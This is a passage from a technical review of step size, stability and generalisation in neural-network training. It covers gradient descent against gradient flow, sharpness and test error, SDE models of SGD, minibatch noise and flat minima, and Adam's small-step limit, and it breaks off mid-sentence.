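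Li, Wei and Ma (2019) study a two-layer network on data where each example contains a clean pattern, a noisy pattern or both. They prove that a network trained with small steps learns the clean pattern first. Examples containing that pattern are then classified correctly and barely affect later updates, so the network has to learn the noisy pattern from the remaining fifth. Large steps keep the network from fitting the clean pattern at first, so it learns the noisy pattern from four-fifths of the examples and the clean one after the step size falls. In a related experiment, they added a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. The small-step network relied on the patch early in training and did worse on unmodified images.

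The proof depends on random noise in every update, which stands in for minibatch noise. Adding noise inside a network trained with small steps, then reducing that noise partway through training, gives the same guarantee, so the benefit does not require large steps. Kamber and Parhi cite six studies from 2017 to 2025 that report better generalisation with large step sizes, but evidence from minibatch training cannot show whether full-batch gradient descent would also generalise better than gradient flow.

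### Full-batch sweeps across the critical step size

Matveev and colleagues varied the step size without minibatch noise. They trained their standard network, which has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, on the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and tested it on the full test sets. For each setting, they computed gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method and recorded the greatest sharpness on its path, which gives the critical step size. They then trained at twelve step sizes from a quarter of the critical value to three times it, and over a wider range that ended where training diverged. Every run in a setting started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss.

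The critical step size depends on the stopping rule. A lower target loss means following the gradient flow for longer. For a tanh network trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error, this raised the maximum sharpness along the flow and so lowered the critical step size.

Below the critical step size, the final sharpness and norm barely changed with η and nearly matched those of the flow. Matveev and colleagues call this the flow-aligned regime. Above the critical step size, with squared error, the final sharpness fell as 2/η and the sum of the absolute weights grew roughly linearly with η, sometimes after a small initial dip. With cross-entropy, the change came at about the same step size, but the final sharpness was below 2/η because sharpness dropped late in training, as Cohen and colleagues had also seen with this loss.

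The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, a ResNet and vision transformers, on the full datasets and on two tables of numerical data. The norm usually grew, whether it was measured by absolute values, squares or singular values. One exception was a set of wider networks on MNIST, in which the norm fell at first and then levelled off.

Even in the flow-aligned regime, gradient descent and the flow reached different weights. In two ReLU networks, the distance between their solutions was already substantial below the critical step size. This fits the earlier finding by Cohen and colleagues that a fully connected ReLU network drifts away from the flow from the start of training. So the two methods agree only on properties of their solutions, which can still make different predictions.

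### Where the lowest test loss occurred

Solutions from the flow-aligned regime never had the lowest test loss. In about half of the 48 settings that Matveev and colleagues list, test loss was U-shaped in the step size, with its minimum above the critical step size, although some of these cases were unclear. In most of the others, test loss was lowest towards the largest step sizes at which training still converged.

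| Training data | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 MNIST images | Two hidden layers, ReLU | U-shaped | U-shaped |
| 5,000 MNIST images | Convolutional, ReLU | U-shaped | U-shaped |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Two hidden layers, ReLU | Lowest at large steps | U-shaped |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Two hidden layers, tanh | Lowest at large steps | U-shaped |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Four or six hidden layers, ReLU | U-shaped | Not tested |
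| All of MNIST | Two hidden layers, ReLU | U-shaped | Probably U-shaped |
| All of CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers, ReLU | Not tested | Lowest at large steps |

No single factor in the table predicts the shape of the curve. Changing the loss function, the depth or the amount of data alone can alter the shape. Some curves may lack a U only because training diverges at larger steps before test loss can rise, as in the one-example model.

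The sweep is somewhat biased towards large steps. Only four of the twelve closely spaced step sizes are at or below the critical value, and nearly all of the wider range is above it. If test loss varied at random between runs, the lowest value would usually come from a step above the critical one. Chance is unlikely to explain why this happened in every setting, though several settings differ only in their target loss and so are not independent. Most settings also use a single random seed, so small differences between neighbouring step sizes may not be reliable.

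With cross-entropy, an intermediate step size can give a lower test loss without giving a lower test error, because test loss can rise as the network becomes more confident even if its predicted classes stay the same, as in logistic regression.

### Flatter solutions that predicted longer sequences worse

Kamber and Parhi's linear recurrent networks made worse predictions on longer sequences when the step size was large enough for training to reach the edge of stability. At each position in a sequence, the network multiplies its summary h by a matrix W₁ and adds the new input multiplied by W₂. Its prediction is W₃h, so an input from i positions earlier affects the prediction through the matrix W₃W₁ⁱW₂.

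Kamber and Parhi simulated a linear system with random noise, for which the best possible predictor, the Kalman predictor, is known. They trained on 16,384 sequences with windows of 4, 8 or 16 steps until the training loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of its minimum, then tested one-step-ahead predictions on new sequences 10,000 steps long. All exact minima agree within the training window, so neither the final training loss nor ordinary test error could explain differences beyond that window.

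The runs with step sizes of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and predicted long sequences almost as well as the Kalman predictor. In the runs at the edge, the error either settled at a higher level or grew without limit, and it grew faster at larger step sizes.

A network can fit a short window and fail later because its summary is multiplied by W₁ at each step. If W₁ has an eigenvalue of 1.05, the corresponding part of the summary grows by a factor of 1.5 over 8 steps but by about 10²¹ over 1,000 steps. Other parts can cancel its effect on predictions within the window, so the training loss does not penalise the growth. Among the runs at the edge, larger step sizes increased the largest eigenvalue, counting only eigenvalues that inputs can excite and that affect the output.

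Kamber and Parhi conjecture that solutions with small eigenvalues cannot be very flat, which would mean that the stability threshold rules out more of them as the step size grows. They have not proved this, but they do prove that the eigenvalues alone do not determine sharpness. Multiplying W₂ by a constant and dividing W₃ by it leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the solution arbitrarily sharp.

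Anil and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022 for transformers, which predicted longer sequences better when trained with large step sizes. The two studies differ in both architecture and task, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect. Together they show that large steps neither always help nor always hurt on longer sequences.

### Does lower sharpness explain lower test error?

The usual explanation for the benefit of large steps is that they lead to flatter solutions, and that flatter solutions predict new data better. In full-batch training there is strong evidence for the first claim, because gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, but the second claim is much less certain.

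Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained a VGG network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99 per cent training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, larger step sizes lowered sharpness and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, they still lowered sharpness, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. At intermediate batch sizes the benefit faded gradually and sometimes reversed. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with similar sharpness but very different test accuracy.

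The plateau does not contradict the sweeps of Matveev and colleagues. The sharpness of the large-batch solutions was close to 2/η, which suggests these runs had reached the edge of stability. The plateau is therefore a comparison among edge-of-stability solutions, and does not show how a run below the critical step size would have performed.

Kaur and colleagues also tried other ways of lowering sharpness. Increasing the batch size and step size in proportion reduced sharpness but left test accuracy unchanged. Sharpness-aware minimisation improved accuracy with small batches, but with large batches it reduced sharpness without improving accuracy. Very strong dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced sharpness and harmed accuracy. With large batches, batch normalisation improved accuracy at large step sizes without consistently reducing sharpness.

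One reason for the mismatch is that sharpness depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself. In the two-weight product xy, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions but have sharpness 2 and about 100. Adaptive sharpness removes this effect by letting each weight move only in proportion to its size. For small movements at a minimum, it replaces each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ with Hᵢⱼ|wᵢwⱼ| before finding the largest eigenvalue. In the example, every entry of the new matrix is 1 at every exact fit, so all exact fits have an adaptive sharpness of 2.

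Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger models. One comparison covered 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative, so sharper models sometimes did better. In several settings, sharper models also had lower error on images unlike those in the training set.

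Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the step size than with test error. If a large step size lowers sharpness and also lowers test error for some other reason, the two will correlate in a sweep over step sizes even though lower sharpness didn't cause the lower error. In a different sweep, the correlation can disappear or change sign.

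The stability threshold limits plain sharpness, not adaptive sharpness. Matveev and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness in real networks also tended to fall as the step size increased, but the threshold alone does not guarantee this.

Data augmentation and weight decay can improve accuracy while increasing sharpness. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer models on three image datasets with six combinations of weight decay, augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation. For each of ten random seeds, all six versions started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. By measures of sharpness that mostly do not depend on rescaling the layers, the regularised networks often reached sharper solutions than the unregularised ones and still had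 better test accuracy. Among the unregularised networks, however, flatter solutions tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

In a small example, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed because a correct boundary had to fit into less space. Randomising the labels also raised sharpness, but test accuracy got worse. This suggests that high sharpness can reflect either a demanding but correct function or memorised noise.

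In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on all of MNIST or on small fractions of it. They estimated the size of the low-loss region around each solution by measuring how far its weights could move in random directions before the loss on the small dataset exceeded a fixed level. Solutions from the full dataset also fitted the small one, but they had much smaller regions and far better test accuracy than solutions trained only on the small one. When Fan and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the batch size instead, the relationship reversed, and solutions with larger regions tended to be more accurate.

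The comparison between dataset sizes shows that a flatter fit to a given training set can generalise worse than a sharper one. However, gradient descent might not be able to find the better solution from the small dataset at any step size, because that solution came from training on more examples, which contain information the small dataset lacks.

Some researchers are still looking for a better measure, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one that it reports correlates strongly with generalisation. That would make the measure useful for choosing between trained networks, but showing that flatness causes good generalisation would require experiments that change flatness while holding other influences on accuracy fixed.

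### Confounds in step-size comparisons

Runs with different step sizes cover different amounts of flow time in the same number of steps. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) compares step sizes on a convolutional network trained with full batches for 5,000 steps. A step size of 0.003 gave the lowest test error for up to 5,000 training examples, 0.005 did best from 10,000 examples upwards, and 0.001 did worse throughout. The run with the smallest step size had covered only 5 units of flow time, while the run with the largest had covered 25. With large datasets, test error was still falling when training stopped, so the ranking partly reflects how far each run had progressed.

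Runs with step sizes below the critical value are at nearly the same point on the flow's path when compared at the same elapsed time kη. This comparison works less well at the edge of stability, where gradient descent can progress faster or slower than the flow. Matveev and colleagues instead matched the training loss, which avoids this problem but requires choosing a target loss.

The choice of target loss can make gradient flow look worse than it would at its best stopping time, if training continues after test loss has begun to rise. Matveev and colleagues varied the target loss but did not choose it using held-out data. On 5,000 MNIST images with squared error, test loss was U-shaped against step size at four targets from 0.1 down to 0.0001, while on CIFAR-10 it had no clear U at any of them. The shape therefore did not depend on the target loss in these settings, but the experiments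 do not show whether the best large-step run would beat the best point on the flow's path.

The scale of the initial weights changes the critical step size and can reverse some of the trends. When Matveev and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 5 or 10, sharpness was greatest at the start of training instead of rising. For the standard network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the U-shaped curve disappeared. At the tenfold scale, training diverged even below the critical step size, and the final norm fell as the step size grew. Their main findings therefore apply to small initial weights, where progressive sharpening can occur.

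Reparameterising the network can have a similar effect without changing the functions it can represent. In the kernel parameterisation, for example, a fixed factor in each layer replaces part of the initial scaling. With this parameterisation, sharpness was greatest at initialisation and did not follow 2/η, although the norm still rose at step sizes above the critical one. The same step size, such as 0.01, can therefore have different effects in different networks, and a fair sweep should express step sizes as multiples of the critical one.

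Batch normalisation adds another difference between gradient descent and the flow. If a normalisation layer cancels any rescaling of the weights w that feed into it, the loss is the same at w and 2w. The gradient must then be perpendicular to w, so gradient flow leaves the length of w unchanged, while each step of gradient descent increases it:

new ‖w‖² = old ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖²

Doubling w halves the gradient and divides the curvature by four. Training with a large step size can therefore reduce the curvature by increasing the norm of the weights, without changing the function the network computes. This may help explain why, in the experiments of Matveev and colleagues, the convolutional network with batch normalisation converged at higher step sizes than the others. It also makes the drop in sharpness harder to interpret, because part of the drop may come from rescaling alone.

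The effect of weight decay depends on both the step size and the length of training. If the loss includes a penalty ½λ‖w‖², the penalty alone multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. With λ = 0.0005, 10,000 steps of size 0.1 would shrink the weights to 61 per cent of their starting size, while 10,000 steps of size 0.01 would shrink them only to 95 per cent. An apparent advantage for the larger step may therefore come from stronger regularisation. In networks with normalisation layers, smaller weights also make each later step larger relative to the weights.

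Data augmentation, such as random cropping, changes the loss that training minimises and usually makes it random from step to step. Sharpness measured on the original images is then the sharpness of a loss that the network did not minimise, and gradient flow computed on those images is the wrong reference. Experimenters can avoid this by generating a fixed set of altered images beforehand and running both gradient descent and gradient flow on all of them.

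### What a fair comparison with the flow requires

Gradient descent and gradient flow must minimise the same loss, including any weight decay, from the same initial weights and in the same parameterisation. Gradient descent must use the full training set at each step, since the flow has no minibatch noise. Computing the flow accurately also takes care when the network has kinks, as ReLU networks do. If a run with very small steps stands in for the flow, halving its step size should leave its test error unchanged.

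A sweep should include several step sizes below the critical one and extend upwards until training diverges. It should record test error and test loss throughout each run. Researchers can then use validation data to choose a stopping time for each step size and for the flow, and measure the final error on separate test data. Every run should follow the same procedure, with several random seeds, because comparing many large step sizes with one flow solution gives the large steps more chances to produce the lowest test error.

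Training below the critical step size can take 50 times as many steps, as it did for Cohen and colleagues' VGG network with batch normalisation. If training is limited to a few hundred steps, the larger step size is the better choice even if gradient flow would eventually predict new data just as well. An experiment with a fixed number of steps can show this practical advantage, but not that large steps lead to solutions that generalise better.

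## Minibatch noise and the small-step limit

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch form that practitioners normally use, estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of B training examples. The estimate equals the full gradient plus noise that averages to zero. Whether the noise still affects training as the step size shrinks depends on how the batch size changes with it.

### Two small-step limits

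Suppose that the gradients of single examples vary around the full gradient with variance σ² in some direction. Averaging B independent examples cuts the variance to σ²/B, so each step gives the parameters a random push of variance η²σ²/B. A run that covers a time T takes T/η steps. If curvature neither magnifies nor shrinks the pushes, their variances add up to

(T/η) × η²σ²/B = (η/B)σ²T

With B fixed, this total goes to zero as η does. For σ² = 1, B = 100 and T = 10, the noise produces a typical displacement of 0.1 at η = 0.1 and 0.01 at η = 0.001. Smaller steps use more batches per unit of time, so more of the noise averages out and the trajectory approaches gradient flow.

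To keep the noise, theorists hold the ratio η/B fixed instead. The limit is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose displacement over time t has variance t. The step size now affects only the strength of the noise. SGD cannot reach this limit by taking smaller steps with η/B fixed, because a batch contains at least one example. A run with η = 0.8 and B = 128 has η/B = 0.00625, so the smallest step size that keeps this ratio is 0.00625, at B = 1.

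*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the SDE is a weak approximation to SGD, meaning that over a fixed time, the average of any smooth function of the weights across many runs differs between the two by order η. But the noise has a variance of order η, so removing it also changes these averages only by order η. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that when the noise covariance does not grow as η shrinks, plain gradient flow is the simplest valid model of SGD. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the SDE to gradient flow at very small steps, and experiments are needed to show whether it is the better model at ordinary step sizes.

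Two runs with the same η/B follow the same SDE, so multiplying the batch size by a factor κ should leave the outcome unchanged if the step size also grows by κ. This linear scaling rule lets engineers spread large batches over many processors and finish in fewer steps. For the run above, the rule would change B = 128 and η = 0.8 to B = 1,024 and η = 6.4 and cut the number of steps to an eighth.

### Where the stochastic equation fails

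The rule fails at large enough step sizes, because SGD has a stability threshold and the SDE does not. Suppose each gradient of the one-parameter quadratic with curvature λ has independent noise of variance s². Under SGD the parameter settles into fluctuations around the minimum with variance ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), while the SDE predicts ηs²/(2λ). For λ = 10, the SDE's prediction is about 5 per cent too low at η = 0.01 and only a quarter of the SGD variance at η = 0.15. At η = 0.21 SGD diverges, but the SDE still predicts a small, finite variance.

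Testing the SDE on a real network by simulating it directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires full gradients and noise covariances at very short intervals. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) introduces SVAG, a method that needs less computation. It replaces each SGD step with l steps of size η/l, each combining the gradients of two independent batches with weights ½(1 + √(2l − 1)) and ½(1 − √(2l − 1)). For l = 5 the weights are 2 and −1. They sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares sum to 5, so the noise variance is five times larger. Five steps of a fifth of the size then add as much noise as one ordinary step. As l grows, SVAG converges to the SDE with an error proportional to 1/l.

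Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. At B = 128 and η = 0.8, SVAG's validation accuracy curves for l up to 32 matched SGD's, so the SDE was a good model. At B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's, although both settings have the same η/B and so the same SDE. When the linear scaling rule breaks down in this way, SGD's performance gets worse while the SDE's stays good.

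For networks with normalisation layers, they also derive a condition that predicts the failure. With minibatch gradients, the growth in the squared length of the weights described earlier averages η²(G + N) per step, where G is the squared length of the full gradient and N is the total variance of the noise. The SDE includes N but omits G, because its steps are infinitely short. If G exceeds N once training has reached a steady state, the SDE's balance between this growth and weight decay is off by more than a factor of two. Larger batches reduce N, so G exceeds N once the batch is large enough.

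The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the scaling rule. With the tolerance that Li and colleagues use in their experiments, the rule must fail for any κ above 2(1 + N/G), where N and G come from one baseline run. If the noise is nine times the signal in that run, the rule can hold for at most a 20-fold increase in batch size. In their tests on a ResNet and a VGG network, the predicted limit was close to the batch size at which test error rose noticeably. A κ below the limit does not guarantee that the rule works. They also give an example in which the scaling rule works although the SDE does not describe the run.

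Adaptive optimisers need a different rule, in which the step size η grows with the square root of the batch size B. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived this rule, along with SDEs for RMSProp and Adam, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. When noise dominates the gradient, these optimisers divide each update by a factor proportional to 1/√B. Making the batch κ times larger therefore already scales the gradient up by √κ, and raising η by another √κ gives the full factor of κ.

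The SDE's assumption that the noise is Gaussian may also cause error. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports evidence from several datasets and models that gradient noise has heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than under a Gaussian, and proposes an equation driven by such noise. Li and colleagues prove that an earlier test for heavy tails could wrongly flag Gaussian noise. They also trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 125 and no data augmentation. SGD reached 89.4 per cent test accuracy and full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of matching covariance reached 89.3 per cent, so any heavy tails made no visible difference to accuracy in this experiment.

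### The stochastic edge of stability

The SDE also leaves out randomness in the curvature. Each batch has its own Hessian as well as its own gradient, but the SDE keeps only the randomness of the gradient and averages the Hessian. Small batches keep the full-batch sharpness below 2/η, but Cohen and colleagues had no criterion that predicted how far below.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose one. They define batch sharpness as

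E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of a batch's loss and E averages over batches. It is the curvature that SGD meets in the direction of each step, measured on the batch that produced the step. The Taylor expansion behind the descent lemma, applied to each batch, shows why 2/η matters. To second order, a step changes its own batch's loss by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_B g, and the average of this over batches is negative exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η.

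Batch sharpness and ordinary sharpness can differ by a factor of two even with only two training examples, such as a pair with losses 0 and 10θ². The full loss is 5θ², with sharpness 10, so full-batch gradient descent is stable below η = 0.2. With batches of one, half the steps leave θ unchanged and the other half multiply it by 1 − 20η. At η = 0.15 that factor is −2, so θ² grows 2.5-fold per step on average. SGD is stable in this mean-square sense only below η = 0.1. Batch sharpness is 20, because the flat example has no gradient and contributes nothing to the average, and 2/20 gives exactly the right limit here. But a condition on single steps need not determine the stability of a whole run, as Andreyev and Beneventano acknowledge, so the main evidence is experimental.

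The experiments used a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet, trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which was lower still for smaller batches. Interventions partway through training give stronger evidence. Raising the step size or shrinking the batch produced a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at 2/η for the current step size. Full-batch sharpness was below 2/η before and after the change, so a rule based on it would have predicted no spike.

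A quantity can settle at 2/η without the run being unstable. SGD with a fixed step size always jitters, even on a gentle quadratic, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that a related ratio, which uses the full-batch Hessian and gradient, sits near 2/η whenever SGD is only jittering. They distinguish jitter from instability by increasing the step size. Ordinary jitter grows a little and settles again, but a run limited by curvature jumps to a different region.

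They also replaced minibatch sampling at a batch size of 16 with artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which disturbs the Hessian as well as the gradient, kept the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient alone did not keep it there, whether the noise was equal in all directions or followed the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance. An SDE can therefore match SGD's test accuracy, as it did for Li and colleagues, and still mispredict the curvature at which training settles.

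A mechanism for the lower sharpness comes from *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, which adds noise to the self-stabilisation loop described earlier. Let α be the rate of progressive sharpening and β the squared length of the sharpness gradient, leaving out its component along the top eigenvector. As in the central flow, holding the sharpness steady takes an oscillation with a mean square of 2α/β, which full-batch gradient descent sustains at a sharpness of 2/η. Under SGD, noise of variance s² along the top eigenvector adds η²s² to the mean square at every step, and the oscillation would grow unless the curvature damped it. The sharpness therefore settles below the threshold by about

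ηβs²/(4α)

The predicted gap is proportional to 1/B because s² is. In a small tanh network at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch of 5,000 images, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network the sharpness fell from about 202 to about 131. The fitted gap in the tanh network shrank as B^(−1.27) instead of B^(−1). The derivation treats the curvature, α and β as constant over the period. Estimates of α were too uncertain to test the predicted size of the gap, so the experiments support only how it scales.

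Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law in the batch size. Part of the disagreement may arise because the two papers measure different gaps. Andreyev and Beneventano measure from 2/η down to the sharpness, while the other paper measures down from the sharpness of the full-batch run, which is slightly above 2/η. In the tanh network, the gap at B = 50 is 9 by the first measure and 17 by the second, and at B = 1,000 the first is negative. Andreyev and Beneventano also found that the final sharpness depends on the history of the run, since cutting the step size midway left it lower than training with the small step from the start. Their experiments cover only image classification, without momentum or Adam.

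### Noise or step length

Large steps increase both the noise and the length of each move, so either could explain a benefit of large steps in minibatch training. SVAG separates the two by shortening the steps while keeping the noise per unit of time the same. At l = 32 the steps are 32 times shorter, and at B = 128 accuracy did not fall. In that setting, long steps were useful only as a source of noise. The comparison without augmentation supports this, since full-batch gradient descent without added noise reached only 75.5 per cent at the same step size.

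That full-batch run used settings chosen for SGD, however. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, asked how well full-batch training can do when its settings suit it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed the full-batch recipe in stages:

| Training recipe | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
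| Full batch, same number of passes through the data | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping caps the length of the full gradient at 0.25, which shortens the step wherever the loss is steep. Longer training and clipping recovered 18 of the 20 missing percentage points, so most of the original gap came from poor optimisation rather than any special property of noise.

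The penalty closed the rest of the gap. To leading order, backward error analysis of minibatch SGD gives a modified loss that adds η/4 times the average squared norm of the batch gradients. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, computing it on fixed blocks of images. Unlike the full-batch penalty, the block version also penalises solutions where the block gradients cancel without being small. Adding it to SGD barely changed accuracy (95.81 per cent), as one would expect if SGD already has this bias.

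The recipe in the table still used random flips and crops. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of every image beforehand and trained on all of them. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 per cent, against 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same copies. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, below retuned SGD at 90.07 per cent but above SGD with default settings at 84.32 per cent.

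These runs show that good test accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require random noise. They are weaker evidence about gradient flow, because the step size peaked at 0.8, the loss still spiked, and the penalty approximates the average effect of the minibatches it replaced. Step length can also matter without sampling noise, since it changed test loss in the full-batch sweeps of Matveev and colleagues. Noise and long steps can each change the solution, and an explicit penalty can partly reproduce either effect.

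### Whether noise favours flat minima

Minibatch noise is usually said to move training towards flat minima. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a network on MNIST using SGD with B = 50 and η = 0.05, then continued from a series of checkpoints in that run with full-batch gradient descent, which settles into whatever valley SGD had reached by then.

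Switching from SGD to full-batch training later led to flatter solutions with lower test loss, up to a point that Yang and colleagues call the freezing time. The runs shared a starting point and a dataset, so these differences came from how long each had trained with noise. Runs switched after the freezing time all misclassified nearly the same test images, which suggests that SGD had settled into one valley. Across step sizes from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, a higher η/B delayed freezing, measured in elapsed time ηt, and led to flatter endpoints. However, test accuracy hardly varied, and part of the flattening during the full-batch phase came only from rescaling between ReLU layers.

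Their explanation uses a model with two equally deep valleys, one sharper than the other, and noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the sharper valley is also noisier. The rate of escape from a valley falls exponentially with the barrier height divided by the noise strength there. If the rate for a flat valley contains a factor of e^(−8), the rate for one with twice the curvature contains e^(−4), which is about 55 times larger. As training proceeds, the barrier grows and the valleys flatten until escapes stop. Stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley at any given moment, but it also delays the end of escapes until a stage when the preference is stronger, and in the model the second effect is larger. Both valleys are stable at the given step size, so this mechanism is separate from the edge of stability.

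Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, reach a similar conclusion with a different measure. They divide the curvature by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities, so that rescaling layers no longer affects the result. Assuming that the loss is zero at every minimum and that the noise covariance is η/B times the Fisher matrix, they derive a long-run distribution for SGD that concentrates on flat minima. In their tests, the noise had roughly the shape of the Fisher matrix but its size did not match η/B, though they argue that the conclusion still holds. A more basic problem is that they assume the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. In a ReLU network, rescaling two layers against each other changes no prediction, so the matrix always has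 a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* reaches the opposite conclusion for some data. It starts from the penalised loss that Geiping and colleagues used. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD is then biased towards the one with the smallest gradient fluctuations, which need not be the flattest.

A two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs shows the difference. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and that each output should copy one input. Let the first layer multiply the inputs by 1/p and 1/q, and the second layer multiply the results by p and q, so the network is correct for any p and q. The trace of the Hessian, which the paper uses as its measure of sharpness, is

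2(p² + q² + 1/p² + 1/q²)

and has its minimum, 8, at p = q = 1. If the labels carry noise of variance 1 on the first output and 100 on the second, the mean squared gradient of a single example is

2(p² + 100q²) + 101(1/p² + 1/q²)

This is smallest near p = 2.67 and q = 0.84, where the trace is 18.7. If both variances are 1, the two expressions are identical and SGD tends toward the flattest solution. The paper proves more generally that, for deep linear networks, SGD reaches the flattest solution only when the label noise is the same in every output direction. With uneven noise, the solution can be arbitrarily sharp.

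Switching to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the drift in the linear network. The theory predicts this because the full gradient is zero at every minimum, so the weights stop moving once they reach one. Fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks also ended up sharper when the label noise was more uneven.

The two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about whether the noise is proportional to the curvature. With squared error, the Hessian near a minimum weights all outputs equally, while the gradient noise weights each output by the variance of its labels. If the variances are equal, the noise is proportional to the Hessian, as Yang and colleagues assume, and reducing one reduces the other. This need not hold if the variances differ. The sharpening result also requires labels that the network cannot fit exactly, because otherwise the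 residual errors and the noise are zero at every solution. It holds for small steps and long training, so it does not cover runs at the stochastic edge, where instability limits the sharpness whichever way the noise would otherwise move it.

Neither result settles what happens to test error. In the linear example every choice of p and q makes the same predictions, so the sharper solution is no worse on new data. Uneven label noise may still be common in practice. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* gives the example of next-word prediction, where a word such as "the" is usually much easier to predict than a noun or a verb, and suggests that this imbalance could help explain why sharpness rises during transformer training.

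## Step size and stability in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Most of the evidence so far comes from much smaller networks that fit a fixed dataset, often with plain gradient descent. Developers pretraining a language model instead use adaptive optimisers and minibatches, raise and lower the step size during the run, and often have so much text that the model sees each passage only once.

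### Adam's small-step limit

The usual optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. For each weight it keeps running averages of the gradient g and of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε) − ηγθ

Here γ is the strength of the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that η goes to zero while β₁ and β₂ stay fixed. The averages then cover such a short stretch of the path that the gradient barely changes along it, so m is close to g, √v is close to |g|, and their ratio is close to the sign of g. *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that, apart from the effect of ε, RMSProp and Adam converge in this limit to

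dθ/dt = −sign(∇L(θ))

Every weight then moves at the same speed, whatever the size of its gradient. On the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, this flow takes both coordinates from 1 to 0 in one unit of time. In the same time, gradient flow shrinks the steep coordinate to two billionths and the flat one to 0.37.

Malladi and colleagues point out that Adam's continuous limit keeps its memory of past gradients only if β₁ and β₂ approach 1 as η shrinks. The limit therefore depends on which quantities are held fixed, and Wu and colleagues list it as unclear. The choice can affect the predicted endpoint of training. In a non-convex test problem in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, the stochastic equation of Malladi and colleagues converged to a different local minimum from Adam, while a newer equation reached the same one. A theorem about ordinary gradient flow therefore need not describe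 AdamW, even at tiny step sizes.

The stability threshold changes too. Adam divides each weight's step by P = √v + ε, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), whose largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), this quantity settles at

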